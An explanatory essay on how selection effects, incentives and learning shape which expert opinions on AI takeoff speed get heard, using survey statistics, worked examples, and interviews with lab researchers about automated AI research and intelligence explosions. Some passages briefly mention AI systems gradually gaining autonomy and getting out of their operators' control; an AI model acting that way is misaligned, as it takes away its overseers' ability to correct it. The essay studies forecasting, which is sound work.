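# Selection effects on who studies and forecasts AI takeoff

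## What takeoff is and how selection can distort the opinions we see

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Guesses about its length range from minutes to centuries, and there is no earlier case to check them against, so people tend to ask what experts think. But an expert's opinion is recorded only if that person decides to study the subject, keep working on it, and write about it or answer a survey. If those decisions depend on what the person already believes about takeoff, the recorded opinions will differ from those of everyone competent to judge. This is a selection effect, a difference between the people one observes and the population one wants to know about, caused by how those people came to be observed.

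Expecting a sudden takeoff may itself lead people to study it. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that takeoff will be sudden, granted that people who expect a sudden one have good reason to start work early, since nothing they do afterwards would matter. People who expect gradual change can wait. Other selection effects, in economics and in mainstream machine learning, may have the opposite effect.

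### Fast and slow

A fast takeoff lasts between days and about a year, which leaves little time to react once it begins. A slow takeoff takes years or decades, and AI has large, visible effects on the world before the most powerful systems exist. Writers define these terms differently. According to AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence on the long-run effects of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes to days, "moderate" if it took months or years, and "slow" if it took decades or centuries.

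The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), defined slow takeoff in a way that could in principle be checked against economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year, roughly today's pace, doubling takes about 23 years. So even a "slow" takeoff includes several years of growth at around six times the present rate. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and that version would itself transform the economy.

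A takeoff can pass this test and still feel abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple example. Suppose AI can replace human labour perfectly and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within one year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, because the total goes from two to four times human output. Four years before the start of that year, AI produced about 1% of what humans did, so the total had nearly doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the small shortfall. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though AI grew from about 1% to 300% of human output in five years. The test also works badly if a takeoff ends in catastrophe before output has ever doubled in a year, because there is no one-year doubling to compare with.

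Another measure does not use economic output. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures takeoff from when AI could easily take over a fifth of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it could take over all of them. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can) arrives by 2100, its author gives about a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than three months, 25% less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten, but warns that these probabilities are not robust. Someone with exactly these views would put 25% on a fast takeoff if "fast" means under a year, and might give a quite different figure for Christiano's test, so a probability of "fast takeoff" is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the person used.

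People can even mean different phases of AI progress when they discuss takeoff. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, distinguishes two in Daniel Filan's interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*. The first lasts until AI becomes good enough to help a great deal with building more AI. The second comes after that point and is when an intelligence explosion would happen, with AI systems speeding up the research that produces better AI systems. A person can think a sudden jump unlikely in the first phase and still expect very fast progress in the second.

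### Speed, dates and danger

How fast takeoff goes, when it starts (people in the field call their answers to this "timelines") and whether it kills everyone are separate questions. Hanson expected gradual progress, with human-level AI at least a century away. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for an early and gradual takeoff, and argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon than if it comes late. If that is right, a group that expects AGI unusually soon could lean towards slow takeoff for that reason.

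Researchers have mostly measured opinions about when advanced AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be, rather than how fast takeoff will be. When Grace and her colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, the median respondent gave a 5% probability to outcomes about as bad as human extinction. Someone could give that estimate whether they expected takeoff to last thirty days or thirty years. Even proof that a group's timelines are unrepresentative is therefore at best weak evidence about its views on takeoff speed.

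### Whose opinions get heard, and where the filters sit

AI safety researchers, who try to prevent advanced AI from doing great harm, write much of the work on takeoff speed. Staff at AI laboratories see systems before the public does, but also have careers and often money tied up in them. Academic machine-learning researchers' views reach the public mostly through surveys such as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which collected predictions from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Economists approach the question through the history of growth and innovation. Forecasters also contribute, including superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions in scored tournaments, though mainly on geopolitical questions.

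Selection can act on any of these groups at several points, the first of which is entry. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a person's view of AI progress as the product of their knowledge about AI and other factors, such as general optimism. People who already expect quick progress seem more likely to join the field, so experts will lean that way even before they learn anything there. AI Impacts suggests that the resulting error amounts to decades. That estimate concerns timelines, and "optimistic" here means only expecting AI early.

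People who find the first arguments unconvincing may also drop out before they meet the later ones, leaving their doubts out of the opinions we see.

Only some of those who stay speak in public. AI Impacts (2015) illustrates this with ten imaginary authors who each write a book about the year 2050, and who each expect AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it because it is part of the world they describe, and the other five have no reason to. The predictions in the books therefore average about 2025, while the average among all ten authors is about 2050, even though nobody has lied or exaggerated. It is harder to say whether real authors behave this way. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* suggests that experts who volunteer predictions may differ from experts whom a pollster approaches. Its only data point is a 1973 poll by Michie, in which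 46 of 63 people working in or around AI put adult-level machine intelligence 50 years away or more. Both examples again concern the date when AI will arrive.

The last filter is the survey itself. Non-response bias arises when people who answer hold different opinions from those who do not. Grace recalled a response rate of about 20% for the 2016 survey, and said her team had tried to keep people from seeing, before they started, that it was about safety and the long-term future. People's views on a subject have less influence on whether they take part if they cannot tell that the survey is about it. An expert panel with a public purpose cannot hide its topic this way, and it may also require more effort. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Interest in AI probably affects who agrees to spend that much time.

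### How large the distortion can get

A short formula covers all of these filters. Give each person in the reference population (the whole group whose opinion one wants to know, silent members included) a credence p, meaning the probability that person assigns to fast takeoff, and a chance s of being observed. The people one expects to see have an average credence of E[sp] / E[s], where E stands for the average over the whole population. Subtract the population's own average, E[p], and the result is:

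mean credence of those observed − mean credence of the population = Cov(s, p) / E[s]

The covariance Cov(s, p) is E[sp] − E[s]E[p]. It is positive when people with higher credences are more likely to be seen, and zero when people's credences are unrelated to their chance of being seen.

The formula comes from survey statistics. Jelke Bethlehem's *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (2009) applies it to online polls that anyone may join, and Bethlehem's *Using response probabilities for assessing representativity* (2012) explains its implications. The bias disappears if opinion is unrelated to participation or if everyone is equally likely to take part. It grows as the average chance of taking part falls, if the other quantities stay the same.

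In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, 100 give fast takeoff a probability of 80% and the other 900 give it 10%, so the mean is 17%. If 20% of the first group and 1% of the second enter the field that studies takeoff, the field gains 20 members from the first and 9 from the second. Their mean credence is (20 × 80% + 9 × 10%) / 29, or about 58%, which is 41 points higher than the mean of the whole group. The formula gives the same gap. E[s] is 0.029 and E[sp] is 0.0169, so the covariance is 0.0169 − 0.029 × 0.17 = 0.01197, and dividing that by 0.029 gives about 0.41.

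Other entry rates give other fields from the same 1,000 people:

| Entry rate, the 100 at 80% | Entry rate, the 900 at 10% | Expected members | Mean credence in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10 | 17% |
| 2% | 1% | 11 | 23% |
| 5% | 1% | 14 | 35% |
| 20% | 1% | 29 | 58% |
| 1% | 5% | 46 | 12% |

The bias here depends on the ratio between the two rates. At 2% and 0.1%, the field would be a tenth of the size and its expected mean would still be 58%, so small size alone does not bias a field. But low participation removes the guarantee against a large bias. Bethlehem derives that the bias can be at most the standard deviation of opinion multiplied by the square root of (1/E[s] − 1). Opinion among the 1,000 has a standard deviation of 21 points. If 70% of them answered a survey, the average could be wrong by at most 14 points. At 20%, the limit is 42 points. For the field of 29, it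 is more than 100 points, which rules nothing out because an average probability cannot be wrong by more than 100 points.

The effects of successive filters multiply. Suppose that people in the high-credence group are twice as likely as the others to pass each of four filters: entering the field, staying in it, publishing and answering a survey. Each difference is modest, but together they make people in that group 16 times as likely to be heard from, and the average among the people we hear from is 55%. Filters that work in opposite directions can also cancel, so a strong bias at one stage does not prove a strong bias at the end.

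Adding more respondents does not correct the bias that arises when people choose whether to take part. Before the Dutch elections of 2006, three polling firms questioned between 1,000 and 2,500 members of volunteer online panels and adjusted the results to match the population. Bethlehem reports that these polls missed by an average of 1.3 to 2 seats per party, compared with 0.4 for a random sample of 2,600 people. One of the online polls gave the Socialist Party 32 seats, but it won 25. In 2005, a Dutch book prize drew more than 90,000 online votes, and 72% of them went to a new translation of the Bible after a campaign by Bible societies and Christian media.

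Pollsters can draw a sample from a population register and later compare their results with an election. Nobody keeps a register of people competent to judge AI takeoff, so s is unknown for the field as a whole, and every method for correcting a biased sample needs some substitute for the register. The figures in the example are invented to show how large the bias can be, and they don't estimate its actual size.

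### Learning, incentives and truth

Suppose instead that the 29 members had entered by lottery, with an average credence of 17%, and that a few years of study had then raised it to 58%. An outsider who surveyed the field would see the same number. This is learning, in which p changes after entry and s plays no role. It is unclear how often this happens with takeoff. AI Impacts published a long list of arguments for and against fast progress around human level, with mostly skeptical verdicts. Grace had the impression that some readers shifted somewhat, but that people probably don't change their minds much overall.

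Or the 29 might still privately think 17% but say 58% because their employer, funders or friends reward it. Such incentives change the credence people state, but not the one they hold. They can also keep people quiet, which filters who speaks. *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* includes the account of someone who tried to discuss larger-scale risks with colleagues at a big technology company's AI lab and came away thinking that engineers and scientists mostly take up ethical questions to the extent that others reward them for it. This is one person's experience of one workplace, and it concerns risk in general, but it suggests that in some places the rewards favour saying nothing.

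A single survey of the field cannot separate the effects of learning, incentives and selection, because each takes different data to detect. Researchers can detect learning by asking the same people for their views before they enter the field and again some years later. They can detect incentives by comparing what people say in public with what they say anonymously, and selection by also surveying people who never entered.

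A field's opinion could be right even if selection alone had shaped it. The 17% in the example is the average opinion of 1,000 people, and "bias" in the formula means distance from that average, not from the truth. The 100 may have read more than the 900 and reached 80% for good reasons, in which case the field's 58% may be the better estimate. Selection weakens a narrower argument, that because most people who study takeoff expect it to be fast, most competent people would expect the same if they studied it.

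## How belief in fast takeoff leads people into AI safety work and AI laboratories

Hanson told AI Impacts that he first met the argument for early work on AI safety more than a decade earlier, when he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky's main argument rested on a scenario now nicknamed "Foom", in which powerful AI appears in one place, all at once, and improves too quickly for anyone to influence it afterwards. In this scenario nobody can predict when or where the AI will appear, so people cannot safely put off the work. Hanson granted that a sudden takeoff would justify starting early, but he thought Yudkowsky and others overestimated how likely it was.

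Hanson thinks it is better to wait before working on most problems, because people understand a problem better once it has taken a concrete form, and they can then use the money and effort they saved by waiting.

### What early work is worth

A simple model shows how credence in fast takeoff affects the decision. Suppose a person can spend a year on AI safety now, or keep that year in reserve until AI systems exist that make the problems visible. If takeoff is fast, the year spent now has some value F, and the year in reserve is worth nothing because there will be no time to use it. If takeoff is slow, the year in reserve is worth more than the year spent now, by an amount D, because the person can aim it at problems they can see. For someone with credence p in fast takeoff, the expected advantage of starting now is:

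pF − (1 − p)D

This rises with p and is positive when p is greater than D / (F + D). If F and D are equal, only people who put more than 50% on fast takeoff should start now. If F is nine times as large as D, the threshold falls to 10%. People who think a badly handled fast takeoff would be a catastrophe, and that work done today could prevent it, will set F very high, so they may join the field even if they think fast takeoff is unlikely.

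The argument also depends on how unpredictable AI's arrival date is. In Hanson's example, AI is two centuries away on average. If it could appear fully formed in any year, there is a one in 200 chance that it appears next year, which he granted is high enough to justify doing something. If progress comes in many small steps, the date might vary by only 10% or so in either direction, and nobody needs to prepare for AI next year. Hanson expects small steps because most innovation has worked that way. The speed of the best locomotive, for instance, rose fairly smoothly.

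People who expect gradual progress can still have reasons to start early. Hanson's interviewers told him that many of their other interviewees wanted to build a research field now, even if advanced AI was far off, because some of today's problems would probably resemble later ones. He replied that it would have made no sense to set up a field in the year 1000 to study nuclear war. Building a field takes years or decades, so the argument works only if AI is about that far away. Field-building therefore attracts people with short timelines, whatever they think about takeoff speed.

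A person may have little influence over where AI leads even if AI transforms the world. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that an English person in 1780 who foresaw the industrial revolution could have done very little to improve its long-run results. In a 2020 question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, a participant suggested that this comparison becomes weaker as takeoff becomes faster. If the first AGI were more powerful than the rest of the world, whoever shaped its properties would have an enormous effect on the future. Garfinkel agreed. A fast takeoff therefore makes early work more urgent and gives the people who do it more influence, and both effects draw people who expect one into the field.

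### Why people joined, and why some changed their minds and stayed

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel estimated that fewer than a hundred people worked on AI safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind. The published case for catastrophic accidents consisted mostly of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, whose standard scenario began with a huge jump in the abilities of a single system. Readers persuaded by these works had probably accepted such a jump, or at least had not found it absurd enough to stop reading.

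Two years later, Garfinkel recalled that effective altruists (members of a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good) who were concerned with the far future had thought AGI would more likely than not come soon, and probably suddenly. They were unsure whether to encourage anyone to take a PhD in machine learning, since it might be too late by graduation. Garfinkel warned that his memory might exaggerate. Another participant said the description mostly did not match his experience, while Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who had moved over from programming languages, said his was closer to Garfinkel's. These recollections make it plausible that belief in a sudden takeoff was common among early entrants, but we can't tell from them how common it was, or whether people held the belief before they joined.

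By then Garfinkel no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, though he still considered AI safety and governance high priorities. He thought that many others had become more skeptical over the previous two or three years, and that Christiano's 2018 post on takeoff speeds had done much to shift opinion. He saw no clear reason why somebody could not have written that post in the mid-2000s. One would expect roughly this delay if the people most likely to write on the subject had entered the field because they accepted the older argument, but the field may also have been too small for anyone to have written it sooner.

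Garfinkel stayed in the field. Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (2023) introduced him as acting director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Asked where people today might have a lasting influence, he pointed above all to the risk that AI systems get out of control. He described systems that gradually become more capable, act with more autonomy and gain access to more important infrastructure, so this risk does not require a sudden jump.

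If many people, like Garfinkel, enter the field with a high credence in fast takeoff and later lower it without leaving, the field's average credence falls and selection at entry has less effect on its opinion over time. But people who rejected the argument for fast takeoff and left for other work are harder to find. If many people did this, the remaining members will be those who still believe the argument or found another reason to stay.

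In 2018, Garfinkel suggested a warning sign that he called "justification drift". If a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons for that interest change, its members may be reasoning towards a conclusion they have already chosen. Hanson described something similar in 2019, saying that more people had distanced themselves from Foom but that he had not heard as many new reasons for starting work early. One possible replacement he discussed was Christiano's account of how things could go badly without a sudden takeoff. Hanson read it as a claim that very intelligent agents are harder for their employers to control, but Christiano replied that this was not what he meant. In Hanson's view, even a successful argument of this kind would show only that the consequences could be especially bad, not that people need to work on them far in advance.

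A more innocent explanation for the changing reasons is that people began writing down different reasons from among those they already held. In the 2020 discussion, a LessWrong contributor said he had long been pessimistic about AI for reasons the classic arguments did not fully capture. Another participant thought that people such as Christiano had started to explain in public what they had believed all along. New arrivals could also have changed the field's average opinion without any existing member changing their mind. The same participant had the impression that more people with machine-learning backgrounds were joining.

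Hanson wanted people who worry about AI to say what percentage of those who share their worry do so for the same reasons. This would be a useful survey question, especially if researchers also asked respondents why they joined the field. The answers would show how much of the field joined because they expected a fast takeoff and how much for reasons compatible with a slow one.

### Speed, dates or danger

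The history of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation that grew up around Yudkowsky, suggests that people do not always enter the field because they are worried about risk. MIRI began with the accelerationist aim of reaching AGI as quickly as possible, and assumed the results would be good. Yudkowsky became worried during its first few years, when he examined that assumption more closely. People at MIRI cite this as evidence that they did not set out to find reasons for alarm, and most of its early supporters were indeed technological optimists.

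This is decent evidence that MIRI's founders did not enter the field because they were afraid of AI. It is much weaker evidence about their views on takeoff speed, because an optimist can expect an intelligence explosion as easily as a pessimist can. Someone who thinks AGI will soon transform everything has a reason to build it, and will have the same reason to worry if they later decide that it is dangerous. The founders could therefore have been selected for high expectations of AI even if their concern about risk came later. MIRI's later recruits joined an organisation already known for its pessimism, so we can learn little about them from its origin.

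Believing in either a fast takeoff or short timelines can be enough to bring someone into the field. The two beliefs can therefore be correlated inside the field even if they are unrelated outside it. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 20% expect a fast takeoff, 20% expect AGI soon, and the two beliefs are unrelated. Of those who hold one or both beliefs, 10% enter the field, compared with 1% of those who hold neither.

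| What they expect | People | Entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, AGI soon | 400 | 40 |
| Fast takeoff, AGI late | 1,600 | 160 |
| Slow takeoff, AGI soon | 1,600 | 160 |
| Slow takeoff, AGI late | 6,400 | 64 |

In the field, 200 of the 424 members (47%) expect a fast takeoff, compared with 20% of the population. The excess comes entirely from members who expect AGI late, 71% of whom expect a fast takeoff. Among members who expect AGI soon, the figure is 20%, the same as in the population. A survey of this field would therefore find that people with short timelines tend to expect a slow takeoff. This pattern comes entirely from how people entered the field, an effect statisticians call collider bias, but readers might think the members had discovered a connection between timelines and takeoff speed.

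The example also suggests that selection for fast takeoff can weaken as AI comes closer. If 80% of the 10,000 people expected AGI soon and the entry rates stayed the same, the field would have 856 members and 23% of them would expect a fast takeoff, three points more than in the population. This assumes that short timelines alone are enough to bring someone in. If so, conclusions about the small field of 2010 or 2018 may not apply to people who join in 2026.

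### What laboratory staff say in interviews

Expectations about AI also affect who joins the companies that build it. Someone who expects AI to stall has less reason to take a job or shares at such a company, while someone who expects it to transform the world soon may want to take part, get rich or make it safer. Interviewers have asked laboratory staff about AI that automates AI research, the process that would drive an intelligence explosion. That topic is closer to takeoff speed than the arrival date of AGI is, but it is still not the same as takeoff speed.

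The largest of these studies is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026). They invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI), four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews.

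Laboratory staff mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. However, one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one laboratory researcher thought AI's contribution to research would increase gradually and visibly. The study shows that the groups differ on how feasible they think automated research is, but not how much they differ on takeoff speed, because the interviewers did not ask for a probability that takeoff would last less than a year.

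Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random. They found seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops on related topics, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including some from a training programme for AI safety researchers. Academics who write about recursive self-improvement probably take it more seriously than other academics, so the gap between laboratories and universities as a whole may be wider than the study found. The researchers also used Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic, to sort participants' answers into the categories they compared, and only one author developed the themes from the transcripts, so small differences between groups are hard to trust.

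Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) came closer to measuring takeoff speed. In March 2024, its interviewers asked five current or former staff of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a human, multiplying the company's mental labour by 900. The interviewees estimated that AI progress would then go two to 20 times faster, but they were very uncertain. Most thought the main limit would be the time needed to run experiments with limited computing power.

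Forethought found all five people through its own professional networks and considered them most representative of researchers who expect quick progress over the next decade. Even so, they disagreed about whether full automation would produce a fast takeoff. Their answers ranged from twice the usual speed of progress to 20 times. If roughly a decade of ordinary progress separates human-level AI from AI far beyond it, that range runs from a slow takeoff of five years to a fast one of six months.

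Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers from companies, non-profits and universities how much of their work AI would automate within five years. Two expected it to write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which might cover half or more of their work. Two others expected only modest help, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four were in between. These answers concern the pace of automation before takeoff, so someone could agree with the two optimists and still expect a slow takeoff.

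### Three explanations for the same statement

A laboratory researcher who says takeoff will be fast may have joined partly because she already believed it. Laboratory staff told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often move to the companies from universities. She may benefit from the belief too. More skeptical participants pointed out that laboratories answer to investors and have an incentive to exaggerate, and a startup founder in the study mentioned the laboratories' need to raise another $20 billion every year. She may also have seen systems that the public has not. One former laboratory researcher thought insiders' views came largely from watching AI improve first-hand and seeing earlier arguments for a slowdown turn out to be wrong.

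The third explanation gives outsiders a reason to listen to her, and it could become more important. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected laboratories to keep AI that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected them to release it to the public. But she would say the same thing under all three explanations, so no one can tell from her statement alone which is correct.

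Suppose a listener starts with a 17% probability of fast takeoff, the average opinion in the earlier example of 1,000 researchers. Suppose also that an insider who goes entirely by what she has seen says "fast" 80% of the time if takeoff will be fast and 20% of the time if it will be slow. She is then four times as likely to say "fast" if takeoff will be fast, so by Bayes' rule her statement should raise the listener's probability from 17% to 45%.

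Now suppose that only a third of insiders go by what they have seen, and that the others would say "fast" regardless, because of selection or interest. The chance of hearing "fast" is then 93% if takeoff will be fast and 73% if it will be slow, so hearing it raises the listener's probability of fast takeoff from 17% to only 21%. But an insider who says "slow" must belong to the third who go by the evidence, and the listener's probability should fall to 5%. Statements that go against a group's known bias are more informative than statements that agree with it.

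Having many insiders does not solve the problem. Ten people who have seen the same unreleased model share one piece of evidence, and they may also have passed through the same hiring process.

Researchers could look for selection at a laboratory by comparing applicants who join with those who turn down an offer, and for the influence of financial interest by comparing staff who hold shares with staff who have sold them. Field and colleagues gave their participants anonymity, and the laboratory staff still mostly saw a clear path, so they were probably not just repeating what their employers wanted the public to hear. People can also come to believe sincerely in something that pays them, however. Field (2026) notes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that these companies often claim in public to be on track to build AI that improves itself, while their researchers worry more about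 automating their own jobs than about automating any others. If staff find the prospect worrying as well as profitable, financial interest seems less likely to fully explain their belief.

If insiders expect faster progress because they have seen a better model, outsiders should move towards their view once the company releases it. A gap that stays the same through successive releases would suggest that selection or interest plays a larger part. Old forecasts offer another test. Six of Owen's eight participants doubted that AI would soon handle well-defined experiments and difficult debugging on its own. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 the best systems were completing AI research tasks that take experts hours or days. Owen's two optimists have so far been closer to the truth than the two pessimists, which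 counts somewhat against the idea that high expectations of automation come only from bias.

### Laboratory statements in 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argue that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should urgently prepare for one. Because people choose whether to sign a paper like this, the number of well-known names on it is weak evidence of what other researchers think.

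Chan and colleagues report several figures from AI companies. Anthropic said that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also said that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Outsiders could not have known either number if Anthropic had not shared it. But both measure how much of the work AI does, and research can still be slow if the remaining tasks or the experiments take as long as before.

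Chan and colleagues are more cautious about acceleration itself. They write that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would trigger an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Such admissions from people with ties to laboratories deserve extra weight if companies benefit from seeming close to an explosion. But companies can also benefit from reassuring regulators, so it is not always obvious which statements go against their interest.

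Whether progress would accelerate after full automation depends partly on r, the returns to research effort, which measures whether the growing AI workforce can outpace the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and gradually fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation. Whether this counts as a fast takeoff depends on the point from which takeoff is measured.

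A shortage of computing power could still prevent an intelligence explosion. Limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not produce one if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the size of the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues say that nobody outside the AI companies has enough data to tell whether it does. To estimate r better, researchers would need to know how the companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The companies hold most of this information, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring them to report it to public bodies and independent auditors. Outsiders could then check insiders' claims about takeoff without having to guess at their motives.

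### When worried staff leave

People also leave laboratories because of what they believe, which can counteract the effect of hiring on opinion inside. Someone who expects a fast takeoff and thinks the company is unprepared has a strong reason to resign. In a hypothetical laboratory of 200 researchers, half expect a fast takeoff. If 20 of that half leave and only five of the others do, the share inside who expect a fast takeoff falls from 50% to 46%, while the share among the 25 who left is 80%.

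Former staff may also speak more freely than current staff, so journalists and the public could hear more about fast takeoff while the laboratory's remaining staff become slightly less likely to expect it. An outsider who listened only to former employees would overestimate how many of their old colleagues agree with them. The effect would reverse if most people left because they had stopped expecting rapid progress.

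Interviews with former staff do not show which kind of departure is more common. Field and colleagues interviewed four former staff, who had mixed views about how clear the path to automated AI research is. Compared with current staff, they had less to gain from optimism about AI progress, but they had also lost access to the newest systems and had chosen to leave. Any of these differences could explain their answers, and four people are too few to tell which.

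## Why skeptics drop out of the debate and seldom write at length

Some people look into the case for fast takeoff, find it unconvincing and turn to something else. They never join the field, so nobody counts them as leaving it, and few publish their reasons.

In *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, a blog post that Noosphere89 (2025) reposted on LessWrong, the economist Philip Trammell described how such departures can mislead the people who remain. His examples include the claims that AI safety research is the most valuable use of philanthropic money and talent, and that Sikhism is true. Neither is about takeoff speed, but his model applies to any unusual claim that takes several rounds of argument to defend.

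### How each round changes the audience

In Trammell's model, a person hears a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. How strong the arguments seem to that person is their true strength plus a random error that averages zero. People who find them too weak leave. The others tell an advocate what still bothers them and hear a second round in reply, and the process repeats. After a few rounds, most of those still listening may believe the claim, even though most people might remain unconvinced if they were picked at random and made to hear every argument.

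In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 are easy to persuade and accept any round with probability 0.9. The other 900 accept any round with probability 0.3.

| Round | People who hear it | People who accept it | Share of listeners who accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 360 | 36% |
| 2 | 360 | 162 | 45% |
| 3 | 162 | 97 | 60% |
| 4 | 97 | 73 | 75% |
| 5 | 73 | 61 | 84% |

Only 162 people hear the third round, and 60% of them accept it. If all 1,000 had to hear it, 36% would accept it. About 97 people accept all three rounds, and three quarters of them come from the 100 who were easy to persuade. An advocate can truthfully say that most people who have studied the third round agree with it, and that most skeptics have never heard it. Of the people who hear the fifth round, 84% accept it, though its arguments are no better than the first round's.

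This rise depends on lasting differences between people. If each of the 1,000 had an independent 36% chance of accepting each round, about 47 would accept all three, but the share of listeners who accept would stay at 36% in every round. Some people probably find speculative arguments about AI more convincing than others do. First impressions can also last, because someone who overrated the first round needs less persuading in the second.

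Charlie Steiner, who commented on the repost, thought people might instead sample all the arguments at different rates and get fed up with the subject as a whole. He didn't think this would change the result much.

A weak or off-putting early argument can even protect the later ones from criticism. Noosphere89 quotes another commentator, 1a3orn, who compared this to advance-fee fraud, in which an implausible story drives away everyone except the people most likely to pay. Suppose that in the example only 60% of the easily persuaded and 5% of the others accept an off-putting first round, while the later rounds stay the same. Then 105 people hear the second round, 68 hear the third and 53 accept it, so the number who hear the third round and reject it falls from 65 to 15. 1a3orn thought belief systems could come to work this way whatever their members intended.

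Some people in AI safety think their own movement has put outsiders off. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with experts in the field, lists insularity and the promotion of weird or extreme views among the mistakes they named most often. They did not agree on which mistakes mattered, and they may not represent the field as a whole.

### When every objection looks wrong

Trammell's second point is about long arguments in which each step seems plausible by itself. A case for fast takeoff can easily have many steps. For example, AI must become able to do all of AI research, it must get better at finding improvements faster than they get harder to find, and a shortage of computing power must not hold it back.

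If 85% of people accept each of an argument's eight steps, and their verdicts on different steps are independent, about 27% (0.85⁸) accept all eight. The other 73% reject the conclusion, but at different steps. In a group of 1,000 where each person stops at the first step they reject, 150 stop at step one, 128 at step two, and so on down to 48 at step eight. The roughly 270 believers outnumber the people who stop at any single step.

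Any step a skeptic rejects has the support of 85% of people. Believers therefore have a large majority on their side in each argument with a skeptic, and can come away feeling that nobody has a good objection, even though they would lose a vote on the conclusion by nearly three to one.

Either side could be right in such a case. If each step has an 85% chance of being true, independently of the others, the conclusion has a 27% chance, and a person who accepts each step and forgets the remaining doubt will be far too confident. But if people usually judge single steps correctly, and independently of one another, a majority of 85% is strong evidence that a step is true. All eight steps would then probably be true, and the 73% would be wrong. Philosophers call this kind of conflict the discursive dilemma.

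People's verdicts on the different steps are unlikely to be independent. Someone who distrusts speculation about future technology will probably reject several steps at once. The more the rejections of each step come from the same people, the closer the share who accept the whole chain gets to 85%. Agreement on the conclusion can therefore fall as low as 27% even when agreement on each step is high, but actual disagreement about takeoff may be smaller.

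Noosphere89 argues that in some fields ability is so unequal that a few people can reach a correct answer well before everyone else, and with less evidence. To outsiders, such a group looks much like one that agrees on a wrong answer because of selection effects.

### Who looks for arguments

The forecaster Nuño Sempere argues that selection affects the arguments as well as their audience, because people find and spread some arguments more than others. This can mislead even a reader who has no prior leaning and never drops out.

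For example, a claim might have 20 good arguments for it and 20 against. If believers search for years and find 16, while skeptics search only on an occasional evening and find four, a fair-minded reader will see four times as many good arguments for the claim as against it. To correct for this, the reader needs to know how hard each side has looked.

The philosopher Stefan Schubert observed that people who find AI less important see less to gain from it and less to fear, so they generally take part less in the debate. He called this "a bit of a selection effect". He named Hanson as an exception, who expects AI to be enormously important eventually but to have smaller near-term effects than many others in the debate expect.

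One side of a debate may have many arguments because it is right. There are far more good arguments for evolution than against it, mainly because evolution happened. So we can't tell just from the number of published arguments for fast takeoff whether people searched in only one direction. It helps to look at what happens when people who have no stake in the answer, or who lean the other way, study the question seriously. AI Impacts, an organisation concerned about AI, compiled a list of arguments for fast progress around human level and was skeptical of most of them, so people inside the field do sometimes look for weaknesses in the case.

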